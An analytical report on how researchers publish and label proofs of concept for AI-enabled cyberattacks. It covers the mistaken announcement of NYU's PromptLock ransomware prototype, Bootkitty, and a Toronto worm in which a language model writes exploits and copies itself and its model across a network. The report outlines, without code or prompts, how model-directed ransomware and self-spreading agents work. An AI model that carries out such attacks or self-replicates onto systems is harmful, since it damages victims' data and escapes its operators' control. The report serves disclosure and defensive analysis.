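# Publishing and Labeling Proofs of Concept for AI-Enabled Cyberattacks

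## What an offensive AI proof of concept is

An offensive AI proof of concept is a working demonstration of a cyberattack in which an AI system does part of the attacker's job. Security researchers build these demonstrations to show that an attack is possible, not to harm anyone. Recent examples include ransomware (software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment) whose code a language model writes during the attack, and a worm (software that copies itself from machine to machine) that works out a separate way into each computer it targets. In computer security generally, a proof of concept, or PoC, can be anything from a few lines of code that crash a program to a complete attack rehearsed on a private network.

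A PoC does the same things as the malware it imitates. Anyone who finds a copy without knowing where it came from has to guess whether a criminal or a researcher wrote it, and companies may spend money and journalists may write stories based on that guess. Researchers therefore have to decide what to publish, whom to tell first and how to label the PoC.

### Why researchers build attacks, and what AI adds

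A defender cannot test a detector against an attack that nobody has built, and a warning without a demonstration is easy to dismiss. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) give roughly this reason in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* for the worm they built at the University of Toronto. Until someone tried, they explain, it was unclear whether such a worm was hypothetical or a near-term danger.

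Building a proof of concept also reveals facts that argument alone would miss. In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) at New York University tested the prototype now better known as PromptLock in a sandbox, a sealed test machine, set up as a company server. In a single run with a single model, the prototype identified nine of the ten sensitive files and encrypted only those nine, so it didn't produce the heavy disk activity that usually exposes ransomware. The researchers recommended decoy files and tighter control of connections to language models.

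Ordinary malware carries out instructions its author fixed in advance. Guan and colleagues call this encoded logic, and contrast it with generated logic, where a model composes the attack after seeing the target. Among other things, the model writes code. The NYU program contains plain-language requests (prompts) instead of attack code and runs whatever the model sends back. Across all the experiments, no two answers were identical. The model was open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's supervision, so no company could refuse the requests or close the account.

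A model can also plan, using the result of each step to choose the next. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an extortion attack that the security company Sysdig says an AI agent carried out from start to finish. The agent entered one server, moved on to a production database and encrypted 1,342 configuration records. When a login it had created failed, the agent made a correct repair in several steps 31 seconds later. A human would have had to read the error, find the cause and write the fix in that time.

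Clark points out that none of the techniques in that attack was new. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, goes further in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). It argues that AI changes how people write malware but not how the malware behaves once it runs, so existing detection still catches it. That seems to conflict with the NYU result. But the samples that reached Palo Alto's customers were mostly conventional programs that had been written with AI's help or disguised as AI products, so they are weak evidence about malware that queries a model while it runs.

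### Exploits and capability demonstrations

People use the name PoC for two different things. The first is an exploit, which is code or a procedure that takes advantage of one particular vulnerability. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a criminals' script that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source administration tool, provided the attacker already had a valid password. The vulnerability came from an exception that a developer had written into the code. Google's analysts concluded from the script's style, which included an invented severity score, that an AI model had helped to find and exploit the flaw, and they reported it to the vendor. If a researcher had written the same script as a PoC, the remedy would have been much the same. The vendor would correct the faulty lines, and the script would stop working once users installed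 the correction.

A capability demonstration shows that a kind of attack is possible, and there is no single flaw for a vendor to patch. In the NYU prototype, for example, Raz and colleagues assume that the attacker is already on the machine, and the program runs with the logged-in user's ordinary permissions. It reads files, encrypts some of them and sends requests to a language model, all of which legitimate software does every day. Telling the model's developer would not remove the copies that people have already downloaded. Guan and colleagues write that patching one vulnerability may close one path for their worm but leave open the wider class of strategies it can use.

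Rules made for exploits are a poor fit for this second kind of PoC. The main tradition, coordinated vulnerability disclosure, is to tell the people who can fix a flaw before telling the public, usually with a deadline. This depends on there being someone to tell, a date by which the fix should be ready, and a period after the fix when publication does little harm. A capability demonstration has none of these. A published exploit also loses value as users install the patch, whereas a method for steering a model through an attack may gain value as models improve.

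The distinction is not perfectly clean. The Toronto worm got into machines through known vulnerabilities, many of them in products that have a vendor, to demonstrate something no vendor can fix. Disclosure rules can cover the vulnerabilities used in such a project without covering the project as a whole.

### Levels of evidence

Claims about AI-enabled attacks differ enormously in what stands behind them, and it helps to sort them into five levels.

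The weakest kind of proof of concept is an idea on paper. For example, Raz and colleagues remark that someone could extend their ransomware to negotiate with its victims, but they did not build that feature. A laboratory prototype runs, but only on systems its makers control. One example is RAGworm, which Guan and colleagues cite as a forerunner of their work. Its makers showed that a prompt could copy itself from one AI email assistant to another.

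The next level above the prototype is a sample found in a repository, meaning a copy of a suspected malicious file held by a security company or in a shared collection. One example is MalTerminal, a Windows program that prompts OpenAI's GPT-4 to write either ransomware code or code that gives an attacker remote control. The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence that anyone had deployed it, and that it might be a PoC or a tool for a red team, the people an organisation employs to attack it as a test.

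In an attempted attack, a real attacker goes after a real target and fails. Several researchers believe a language model partly wrote the ransomware FunkSec. Unit 42 found seven variants of it on customers' machines and reports that its software blocked them. The two-factor exploit falls just short of this level, because Google thinks it may have stepped in before the criminals used the exploit.

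A confirmed attack with a victim ranks highest. In November 2026, Baciu described in *3AM Hits European Schools* how an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group broke into a school in the United Kingdom and built connections from its network to those of other schools.

Only attempted and confirmed attacks count as "in the wild", meaning that a real attacker used the tool against a real target without permission. The term is often used more loosely. SentinelOne, the security company that found MalTerminal, presented it in a talk called *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, although the evidence so far does not show that MalTerminal was used in the wild. Google Threat Intelligence Group was more careful in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), which gave every malware family a status. It labeled PromptLock "experimental" and PROMPTSTEAL "observed in operations". The Russian state group APT28 used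 PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine, which was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

Most of what analysts collect is at the lower levels. Unit 42 gathered 405 samples with at least a slight connection to AI and found 12 of them on its customers' machines. The other 97 percent turned up only in sandboxes and on VirusTotal, and PoC code made up the largest group. The count covers only one company's customers, and the records stop in June 2025, more than a year before publication, so it excludes later attacks such as the one on the school.

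These levels grade the attack, but the evidence that AI took part may be much weaker than the evidence for the attack itself. Baciu separates attacks in which a model writes the malware, speeds up human engineers, or runs the intrusion itself. The school case looked like a mixture of human and machine. The break-in is certain, and AI involvement is a good inference from the timing. Each of nine retries came 40 to 101 seconds after the previous attempt, regardless of how much of the command had changed, which suggests a model was rewriting it. But the investigators never reached the attacker's computer, so they could not say which model was involved or rule out a person pasting text back and forth.

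### VirusTotal and detection names

Many samples are discovered through VirusTotal, a Google-owned website that checks files for malware. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, anyone can upload a file, and the service checks it with more than 70 antivirus scanners. The uploader and the companies behind the scanners get the results. Other users can read the report and add comments. VirusTotal may also share the file with antivirus partners and paying customers, who search the collection for new threats.

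An upload is therefore a kind of publication, even if the uploader doesn't intend it. ThreatDown's *Why you shouldn’t automate your VirusTotal uploads* describes a March 2022 warning from Germany's federal cybersecurity agency that organisations were sending suspicious email attachments, including confidential documents, to VirusTotal more or less automatically. Upload counts are also a poor measure of attacks, because companies upload known AI malware to test their own defences, and Unit 42 found that one organisation had uploaded the same file repeatedly within a short time.

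VirusTotal's *Private Scanning* is an alternative that keeps files within the user's organisation. However, VirusTotal encourages customers to upload a file publicly if the private scan clearly suggests that it is malicious. That is sensible advice for a company under attack, but a researcher who followed it after scanning a prototype would share the prototype with the security industry.

Security companies actively search for suspicious files. SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay* describes a search through a year of VirusTotal's holdings for prompts and API keys, the passwords that let software use a service. A program needs both to consult a commercial model. The search found more than 7,000 samples containing keys. The researchers then used a language model to judge which prompts looked malicious, and MalTerminal was among the finds.

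A company that decides a sample is malicious gives it a detection name. Many follow a 1991 naming scheme from the Computer Antivirus Research Organization (CARO). Microsoft's analysts study a threat and then determine each component of its name. The malware widely known as Sunburst is Trojan:MSIL/Solorigate.BR!dha in Microsoft's products. "Trojan" is the type, "MSIL" the platform it runs on, "Solorigate" the family, "BR" the variant and "!dha" a modifier. Vesselin Bontchev, an antivirus researcher quoted by Zeltser, says the scheme's main principle is to group malware into families by the similarity of its code. G DATA's *Taming the mess of AV detection names* (2019) says there is no clear line between a new family and another variant of an old one.

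Companies often give the same malware different names. Microsoft attributes this to who found the malware first, what the media call it, and each company's own naming rules. For example, the Ukrainian authorities use the name LAMEHUG for the malware that Google calls PROMPTSTEAL.

The greater difficulty for a PoC is that the format has no component for who made the program, why they made it, or whether anyone has used it in an attack. The type describes what a program does on a computer, so a laboratory prototype that encrypts files can correctly be labeled ransomware. Grouping by code similarity is also harder when a model writes new code on every run, so analysts have to compare the prompts and the surrounding program instead.

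### The people involved and the two risks

Researchers at universities and security companies make the PoCs and present them at conferences. Academic conferences such as USENIX Security ask authors to discuss the ethics of their work, while companies share their findings at industry events such as LABScon, which SentinelOne runs. University press offices then publicize the papers. For example, NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* used Google's findings about real attackers to draw attention to the university's own prototype.

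Security companies find malware samples, name them and publish reports, and they also sell protection. Unit 42's study of AI malware lists the Palo Alto products that stop it. Journalists depend heavily on these companies because few reporters can analyze a sample. Defenders, who look after the computers of a school, a hospital or a firm, come last in the chain and must decide which warnings deserve their time.

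Publishing a PoC may help attackers. The intruder at the British school brought several public tools, including a published script aimed at backup software. Google reported in May 2026 that APT45, a North Korean group, had sent a model thousands of prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check PoC exploits. Both cases involve exploits or ready-made tools, so they don't show how much an attacker would gain from a capability demonstration.

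A PoC may also mislead defenders. The security company ESET at first mistook PromptLock for an active threat, as NYU Tandon acknowledges. Corrections can also mislead defenders if they conclude that the whole danger was academic. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* paired the correction with a report from the AI company Anthropic about criminals who had used its coding tool to steal data from real organisations and had demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000.

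Reducing one of these risks tends to increase the other. Working code and full prompts would let a defender test a product or recognise a stray copy of the prototype, but they are also what an attacker would most want. If the researchers withhold them, outsiders have less evidence for judging how serious the threat is or identifying an unexplained file on VirusTotal.

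## How research prototypes came to be reported as real malware

On 26 August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had discovered PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. PromptLock was the prototype from New York University, which had not yet published anything about it. Nine months earlier ESET had announced the first bootkit of its kind for Linux, which students in South Korea had made. In both cases ESET suspected a proof of concept from the start and said so, and the makers came forward only after the story had spread.

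### What the NYU team built

The researchers call their program Ransomware 3.0. Washington Square News (2025), NYU's student newspaper, reports that they began work in late July and finished testing by the end of August. The program runs in four phases. In the reconnaissance phase it identifies the type of machine it is on and lists the user's files. In the leverage phase the language model picks out files that look sensitive and tries to extract their contents. In the launch phase the program copies those files to a remote server, encrypts them or destroys them, depending on the model's output. In the notification phase the model writes a ransom note tailored to the victim.

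Raz and colleagues tried this on a virtual personal computer, a virtual company server and a Raspberry Pi (a small, cheap computer) standing in for an industrial controller. For each machine, they prepared ten sets of 200 to 500 files, with ten sensitive files in every set, and they tested two open-weight models. The larger model identified 69 percent of the sensitive files on average and the smaller one 63 percent. Both did far worse on the controller, where an important file is often an ordinary configuration file rather than anything private. The attack then worked on 96 percent of the files the larger model chose and 90 percent of those the smaller one chose.

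The larger of the two models often refused to read out the contents of private files, although the program continued without them. The smaller model refused less often but made more mistakes. It encrypted files in eight runs, and its encryption code contained errors in seven of them. Raz and colleagues say that an attacker could usually allow for these errors when decrypting, but that in rare cases the encryption might be weak or the files lost for good. The samples that ESET found used the smaller model.

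A complete run used about 23,000 tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies charge. The researchers ran the models on their own server, but estimated that a run would cost about $0.70 at OpenAI's GPT-5 prices. The estimate is good evidence that the model would be a minor expense for a criminal. It doesn't show that a criminal could get a commercial provider to run the attack at that price, because the provider may block such requests.

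The researchers also state that the program relies on an attacker to get it onto the machine, and that they left out any means of hiding from security software, gaining higher privileges or spreading to other computers. A criminal would have to supply the way in, and probably much of the missing functionality, before the prototype could do what ransomware gangs already do.

### From upload to correction

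The confusion began when the NYU team uploaded its program to VirusTotal during final testing, as reported in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*. NYU later explained, in iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, that it had not clearly marked the program's academic origins. At that point, only the team could say who had made the file and why. A public comment on the VirusTotal report or a sentence inside the program would probably have been enough. A private scan would have kept the file out of the shared collection.

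Anton Cherepanov, a senior malware researcher at ESET, then found the program. In an interview on ESET's website, he says he checks new VirusTotal uploads every day for threats that are novel or that antivirus products have missed. The NYU program met both criteria, and Raz told CyberScoop that it had evaded all the major antivirus vendors. CyberScoop's *Researchers flag code that uses AI systems to carry out ransomware attacks* dates the discovery to 25 August, while Bloomberg Law's *Flagged AI-Powered Ransomware Was NYU's Work* (2025) puts it on the morning of 26 August, the day of the announcement. On either date, ESET announced the discovery within about a day.

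Cherepanov knew nothing about the upload's origin except that it came from the United States, but he had clues to its purpose. The ransom demand used a Bitcoin address that reportedly belongs to Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's anonymous creator, so a criminal using the program as it stood would have collected nothing. ESET's monitoring found no sign of the program on its customers' computers. The function for destroying data looked unfinished.

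That last clue may have been misleading. Raz and colleagues report that destruction worked in at least nine runs out of ten on the controller, so perhaps the uploaded copies were earlier versions. The overall judgement was still right, but ESET didn't know whom to contact. VirusTotal presumably knew more about the uploader's account than its customers can see, and might have been able to pass on a question.

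ESET then named the program PromptLock and gave it the detection name Filecoder.PromptLock.A, in which "Filecoder" indicates that it encrypts files. The new name made the later correction harder to follow, because the researchers were about to publish a paper that used a different name, Ransomware 3.0. A defender who had read about PromptLock had no reason to connect it with the paper. Only ESET and the researchers together could make that connection, and neither yet knew about the other.

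When ESET (2025) announced PromptLock in a research post, it called the program "the first known AI-powered ransomware", but said two sentences later that nobody had seen it in actual attacks and that it was probably "a proof-of-concept (PoC) or a work in progress". The company explained on X that it felt a responsibility to tell the security community anyway. In its press release of 27 August, ESET (2025) dropped the word "known" from the headline. It repeated that it considered PromptLock a proof of concept but added that "the threat it represents is very real". Cherepanov was calmer in the interview, saying that the current implementation "does not pose a serious threat".

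ESET could have waited a week with little harm to defenders, since there were no known victims and its own expert thought the program unimpressive as a weapon. It is less clear that the NYU team would have come forward if ESET had stayed silent. NYU had published nothing for ESET to find, and the team announced its project early because of the publicity. Asking publicly whether anyone recognised the file might have worked better than either waiting or announcing it as the first of its kind.

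Some reporters then left ESET's qualification out of their openings or subheadings. CyberScoop's first story opened with ESET's claim to have found AI-powered ransomware "in the wild" and quoted the company's doubts further down. A subheading in Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* attributed the program to "hackers". The reporters didn't know who had written it, but they could have said at the top that ESET thought it was probably a PoC.

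The correction came from NYU researchers, who contacted ESET and pointed to their newly released paper, SecurityWeek reports. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says that ESET learned the truth two days after its announcement. ESET did not update its post until 3 September, which, if NYU's date is right, was most of a week after the company knew. The update says that the NYU prototype "closely resembles" the VirusTotal samples and that this supports ESET's belief that PromptLock was a PoC. It adds that ESET's "findings remain valid".

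Reports correcting the story introduced new errors. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* says that analysts mistook the program for real malware, and iTnews reported that ESET had judged it to be the work of malicious actors. Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* said that ESET had claimed to find it in the wild. None of these accounts matches what ESET published. iTnews and Washington Square News also reported that the models identified between 63 and 96 percent of the sensitive files. In the paper, 63 percent is the smaller model's average for identifying files, but 96 percent appears to be the larger model's success rate in attacking files it had already chosen.

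The episode doesn't support Raz's claim to iTnews that such systems are "sophisticated enough to deceive security experts". The experts suspected on the first day that the file was a PoC. They couldn't tell who had written it, but that would have been just as hard with a crude program that carried no label. The evidence on whether an AI-directed attack is viable comes from the test results, which would be the same if nobody had found the file.

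The team also had little reason to regret the mistake. Raz called the upload a "stroke of luck" and told CyberScoop that presenting the program as in the wild "really made coverage widespread". There is no sign that the researchers planned this. Still, ESET got a discovery and the university got attention, while the confusion hurt defenders, who had to work out whether the warning concerned them.

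### Was it the first?

ESET still calls its sample the first known AI-powered ransomware, and the word "known" makes the claim defensible. If the term means ransomware that queries a language model while it runs, nobody seems to have publicly described an earlier sample by 26 August 2025.

PromptLock was probably not the first such program, although the headline of ESET's press release called it that. The following month, SentinelOne's researchers presented MalTerminal, which gets its attack code from GPT-4. The Hacker News reports that MalTerminal contacts a service that OpenAI deprecated in early November 2023, so someone probably wrote it before then, nearly two years before the NYU project. SentinelOne itself says only that MalTerminal is potentially the earliest known malware of this kind.

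The label "AI-powered ransomware" is older too. *Survival of the Stealthiest* (Levenberg, Sviazhina and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 conference paper titled *RansomAI: AI-powered ransomware for stealthy encryption*. Raz and colleagues mention two other forerunners: a project that combined several language models to produce working ransomware, and BlackMamba, a program that records keystrokes using code that a model writes as the program runs. Model-generated ransomware and attack code written during an attack therefore both existed already, though not necessarily in the same program.

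The NYU team claims more narrowly that, to its knowledge, it was the first to demonstrate and evaluate ransomware in which a model directs every phase of an attack. This claim is more defensible, because nothing in SentinelOne's description of MalTerminal, which writes code on request, suggests that it runs a whole extortion campaign.

ESET's update also refers to the first known "case" of AI-powered ransomware, an odd word choice because the ransomware had no victim. The OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) classes the episode as a hazard rather than an incident for that reason.

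### Did a usable sample get out?

Raz and colleagues state in their paper that "no usable ransomware samples were released". But ESET's post lists seven samples from VirusTotal, four for Linux and three for Windows, and VirusTotal's paying customers can obtain files from its collection. The statement can be true only if "released" means deliberately published, or if the files were not usable.

NYU's explanation points to the second reading. NYU described the prototype as "non-functional outside of the contained lab environment" in an announcement quoted in Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*. That is plausible for the file as uploaded, because the program can do very little without a language model to answer its requests.

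But this is a weak barrier, as Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* shows. To develop ways of detecting the program, researchers at Splunk, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, connected a sample to a model on their own equipment. The sample began sending requests and receiving code. Their machine was too slow for the whole sequence, so they submitted the remaining requests by hand. After small changes, one of the resulting scripts encrypted their test files. Splunk therefore showed that the main parts of the attack worked outside NYU, though it didn't reproduce the complete attack from the file alone.

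The upload also gave others access to some of the material the team wanted to withhold. Raz told CyberScoop that the researchers were withholding scripts, requests to the model and records of the program's behaviour because attackers might exploit them. But the program itself contained its prompts, and ESET extracted them and published images of some.

A more accurate statement would have been that the team had not deliberately released a working sample, and that copies that needed an external model were on VirusTotal. The harm so far looks small. When Google reviewed AI malware later in 2025, it still classed PromptLock as experimental.

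### Bootkitty

ESET had been through much the same sequence in November 2024 with a bootkit that had nothing to do with AI. A bootkit is malware that loads before the operating system, so it can switch off protections before they start. This one attacked UEFI, the software that starts a modern computer. Until then, all known UEFI bootkits had targeted Windows.

In November 2024, someone uploaded a file called bootkit.efi to VirusTotal. In a press release on 27 November, ESET (2024) announced that it had found the first UEFI bootkit for Linux and said that the file looked more like a proof of concept than the work of an attacker. One reason, according to ESET's technical post (2024), was that the program worked on only a few versions of Ubuntu, a popular kind of Linux. Another was that it altered the system at fixed positions in memory without checking which version was running, so it could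 crash a computer instead of taking it over. ESET found no victims in its monitoring.

Unlike the NYU program, the file contained several hints about its makers. It could display its name, "Bootkitty", in letters made of typed characters, and a list of people who might have written it. ESET found one of those names on the code-sharing site GitHub, but the profile had no related project, so the company could not confirm that the names were genuine. The program also wrote "BoB13" into the system's version information. It contained the string "BlackCat" too, which researchers use as a name for a well-known ransomware gang. ESET judged this a coincidence, partly because the gang uses a different name for itself and writes its malware in a different programming language.

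ESET updated its post on 2 December, making the meaning of "BoB13" fairly obvious. Students in Best of the Best, or BoB, a South Korean program that trains security specialists, had told the company that Bootkitty appeared to be theirs. They said they wanted to raise awareness of the risk, but "few bootkit samples were disclosed prior to the planned conference presentation", and they did not explain how. heise online's *UEFI bootkit "Bootkitty" for Linux is a university project from South Korea* reported that one of the developers had confirmed the origin. *BOOTKITTY*, a paper by Lee, Kwon and colleagues, later appeared at a workshop of USENIX, a computing association. Its name and its authors, who are mostly from Korean universities, suggest that it describes the same project.

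ESET again insisted that its post "remains accurate", but it worded the claim more carefully than it later would for PromptLock. It updated the post to describe Bootkitty as "the first UEFI bootkit proof of concept for Linux OS". In its PromptLock update, ESET acknowledged the proof of concept in one sentence but didn't mention it when it claimed that PromptLock was a first.

SecurityWeek's *Prototype UEFI Bootkit is South Korean University Project; LogoFAIL Exploit Discovered* reported that students had made Bootkitty, but also that it could do more than ESET had first thought. ESET had written that Bootkitty could not run on computers with Secure Boot, a check on software at startup, unless the attacker's certificate was already installed. According to the article, the project also included an exploit for LogoFAIL, a motherboard vulnerability, that could get past Secure Boot.

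### What AI adds to the problem

Neither misunderstanding depended on AI. Both groups had working attacks but had not yet published when copies reached VirusTotal without an explanation. ESET's analysts recognised each time that the file was probably a PoC, but they could not identify the authors from it, even when it seemed to list their names. A short statement from the makers would have helped much more than better analysis, and they were free to make one before anybody asked.

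It is hard to say how often this happens, because these two prototypes were recognized as research only when their makers spoke up. Nobody has publicly claimed MalTerminal, so its purpose is still unknown. Unit 42's finding that researchers and security testers account for most AI malware samples suggests there will be more such cases.

AI makes a prototype harder to assess. ESET could find Bootkitty's weaknesses by reading its code and explain why it would crash on the wrong version of Linux. PromptLock's file contains prompts for a language model, so the quality of the attack depends on which model is used. In the NYU tests, the larger model always produced correct encryption code, while the smaller one usually did not. Testing such a file with one model therefore tells an analyst little about what it would do with a better one. A statement that a prototype doesn't work outside the laboratory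 can also become outdated as models improve, even if the prototype hasn't changed.

The code that PromptLock requests changes on every run, but Cherepanov points out that the program making the requests stays the same, so security products can flag it. If NYU had told antivirus companies which files were its own, the companies could have matched any stray copies exactly.

Claims to be the first are also vaguer when they involve AI. Another researcher can check a claim to "the first UEFI bootkit for Linux", since a program either attacks the UEFI boot process on a Linux computer or does not. "AI-powered" might mean that a model wrote the program, that the program consults a model or that a model directs the attack. The interviewer on ESET's own website asked Cherepanov how he could be certain that OpenAI's model had created the malware. He replied that the code contained references to the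 model, but those show only that the program used the model, not that the model wrote the program.

A criminal explanation for PromptLock was also quite believable in August 2025. That month, Anthropic reported that its coding tool had been used for real extortion targeting at least 17 organisations. A reader who saw both stories had good reason to think PromptLock was part of the same trend.

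## What researchers release and what they hold back

The word "released" can be misleading, as the NYU team's statement about its samples showed. A team with a working attack decides separately whether to release each part of it. For example, it can publish the measurements but withhold the code, or describe the method without naming the model.

### Eight separate choices

The table shows what each part of a PoC offers a defender, a reviewer checking the result, and an attacker. The last column lists Guan and colleagues' choices for the Toronto worm in June 2026. A binary is a program in a form a computer can run directly, and a detection signature is a pattern that security software can look for.

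| Part | Defender gains | Reviewer gains | Attacker gains | Toronto worm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that the attack works | A reason to prepare | A statement to test | Confidence that the effort can pay off | Published |
| Measurements | An idea of speed and scale | Evidence for the claim | A list of weak points to improve | Published, but raw data restricted |
| General method | Ideas about where to block the attack | Grounds for judging whether the results are plausible | A starting design | Published in outline |
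| Model's name | A realistic model to test against | A way to repeat the test and compare models | Time saved in choosing a model | Withheld |
| Prompts | Text to search for in suspicious files | A view of how much help the model had | Working instructions | Withheld |
| Code | An attack to run against their own products | Full replication | Most of the work already done | Withheld, with vetted access planned |
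| Binary | An exact sample for testing detectors | A check on behaviour but not on design | An attack that may take little skill to run | Withheld |
| Detection signatures | Quick protection against copies | Evidence that the attack leaves traces | A list of habits to change | Described in general terms |

Even measurements can help an attacker. Guan and colleagues report that in about two-thirds of the worm's failed break-ins, it had found the right weakness and chosen a suitable technique, but its attack code was faulty. An attacker could conclude that a model with better coding skills would improve the worm more than a cleverer strategy. But defenders need the same fact to predict how quickly the danger will grow.

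The most sensitive part of a proof of concept is usually the part an attacker cannot easily get elsewhere, and that part has changed as models have improved. In 2024 Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois reported that an agent using GPT-4 had exploited 87 percent of 15 known vulnerabilities. Anyone could pay to use GPT-4, so the researchers withheld their prompts, as OpenAI had asked.

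Two years later, Anthropic did almost the opposite with Claude Mythos Preview, restricting the model but publishing the gist of the prompt. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a prompt that was little more than a request to find a vulnerability in a program. In one test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits 181 times, while the company's previous model had done so twice in several hundred attempts. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, write that they were most worried by the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into complete attacks.

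The Toronto worm uses a model that anyone can download, but an attacker would still need the software around it, which researchers call the harness.

### The worm and its results

The worm starts on one machine and looks for others within reach. For each target, the language model examines what the machine is running, identifies a possible weakness and writes an attack. If the attack succeeds, the worm installs a copy of itself on the machine, which then looks for further targets independently. If the machine has a GPU powerful enough to run the language model, the worm installs the model there too. Copies on weaker devices use the model on those machines. Disconnecting one machine therefore doesn't stop the others.

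Small models are poor at this work by themselves because they lose track of what they have tried and make coding mistakes. The harness records discoveries, supplies advice relevant to the current target and handles routine tasks that the model would often get wrong. Guan and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations underestimated small models because they tested them with much simpler harnesses.

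The researchers tested the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers, Windows systems and small connected devices. Each of the 15 runs lasted seven days, without human guidance. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. It took about five days to reach half the network.

The worm copied itself to 62 percent of the network. The paper also states that it exploited 73.8 percent of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70 percent. The higher figure appears to come from dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 vulnerabilities identified.

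Much of this success came from repeated attempts. Only 44 percent of individual attempts to take over a machine worked, but other copies of the worm kept trying. The researchers also included three machines with vulnerabilities that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm read published information about these vulnerabilities and took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the three, one document with public exploit instructions was enough.

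The 62 percent figure isn't a forecast for a real company, because the network was an easy target. Every machine had at least one planted weakness and could be reached from every other, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. Guan and colleagues acknowledge these conditions and say that even basic division of the network would substantially limit the worm.

The main experiments didn't fully test the claim that each new infection costs the attacker nothing, because the worm's copies used a shared pool of GPUs that the researchers provided. The team separately tested whether the worm could set up its model on a captured GPU machine, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. The experiments show that each part of the cycle is possible, but the main runs didn't test them together. The researchers say the spread might have been slower if the worm had started with one machine able to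 run the model.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a separate study of attacks on AI agents, calls the Toronto team's 2026 experiment stronger evidence for autonomous adaptation than for covert operation. That seems right, since the team chose not to build a worm that hides.

### What the Toronto team withheld

Guan and colleagues gave the worm no tools for covering its tracks and left out improvements that would mainly have helped it hide. That decision may have been the team's best safeguard, because features that were never built cannot leak. The NYU upload shows that a file can get out even when a team intends to withhold it.

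The choice has a drawback for defenders. The worm leaves recognisable traces, such as connections on unusual network ports and the same stolen passwords appearing on many machines. The researchers published these as things to look for, but warned that they result from the prototype's limits. A criminal could direct the model to avoid them. The published traces would therefore be more useful for catching a copy of this worm than a new one built by somebody else.

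Guan and colleagues have not released the code, and they restrict the agent's settings and the experimental data to team members. They also removed details of the harness from the paper. They say they consulted Canadian science, security and defence bodies before publication and asked how to disclose the work without helping attackers. This is more than the NYU team appears to have done before its upload. However, the consultation was not an independent check of the results, and a grant partnership that included Canada's defence research agency helped fund the project.

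Withholding the model's name is harder to defend, because it probably hinders reviewers more than attackers. The paper reveals that the model is an open-weight model from 2025, that it fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and that the team did no further training on it. A capable attacker could try the likely candidates. A reviewer could try them too, but if the experiment failed, the reviewer wouldn't know whether the cause was the wrong model or a weaker harness.

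The team plans to release its test network and containment methods when the paper is formally published. Other researchers could then build their own agents and compare them on the same 33 machines. They could not repeat the original experiment, but they could find out whether the network was unusually easy to attack. Because the worm sometimes rewrote its own code after a failure, the team placed the containment barriers outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not alter them.

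The university plans to give the code itself only to researchers whose identity and defensive purpose it has checked. iTnews' *Researchers build self-replicating AI worm with BYO LLM* reported that the university had already established a vetting process. As of late June 2026, however, the team's own website still described the process as in development, and there is no public sign that access has opened since.

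Vetted access is easier for AI companies than for universities. The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, while OpenAI shared similar technology with hundreds and later thousands. A company can keep its model on its own servers, watch how customers use it and close an account. If the University of Toronto sends someone the worm's code, it cannot take the copy back. The university could instead let outside researchers run the worm only on its own machines, but this would slow the work and exclude people who cannot travel there or connect remotely.

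### Can anyone check the result?

Without the code, prompts or model, outsiders cannot repeat the experiment, so they have to trust the team's numbers and its judgement about what counts as a fair test. The same team built the worm and chose the weaknesses in the network. The harness contains a library of advice for different kinds of attack, and readers cannot tell how closely that advice matched those weaknesses. If it matched closely, the model did less of the reasoning than the paper suggests.

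Because the worm could rewrite itself, the researchers examined the machines directly for signs of control and running copies instead of relying on the worm's own records of success. This makes the count of infected machines more believable, but it doesn't show how much help the model received.

Guan and colleagues reply that they published enough for scientific scrutiny without providing a blueprint. They think criminals, states and others are probably doing similar work, and that keeping quiet would have been unethical. They also expect vetted access to let qualified researchers reproduce the results.

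This is a good reason for publishing a warning, but it doesn't yet solve the problem of replication, because the promised access apparently hasn't opened. In the University of Toronto's *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models* (September 2026), the team's leader, Nicolas Papernot, says that part of the problem with AI is that nobody outside a company can see what its systems are doing. Outsiders have the same difficulty in judging his team's worm, although keeping a worm secret is far easier to justify than keeping a commercial product secret.

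Other research makes the general claim more credible. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), which appeared a month before the Toronto paper, found that open-weight models could already break into simple targets and copy themselves there. It names the open-source agent tools used in its experiments. In October, Ahmed's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Power Self-Spreading AI Worms* (2026) reported Anthropic's finding that small models can set up the server software needed to run a language model on different kinds of hardware. The Toronto worm has to do this whenever it takes over a GPU machine.

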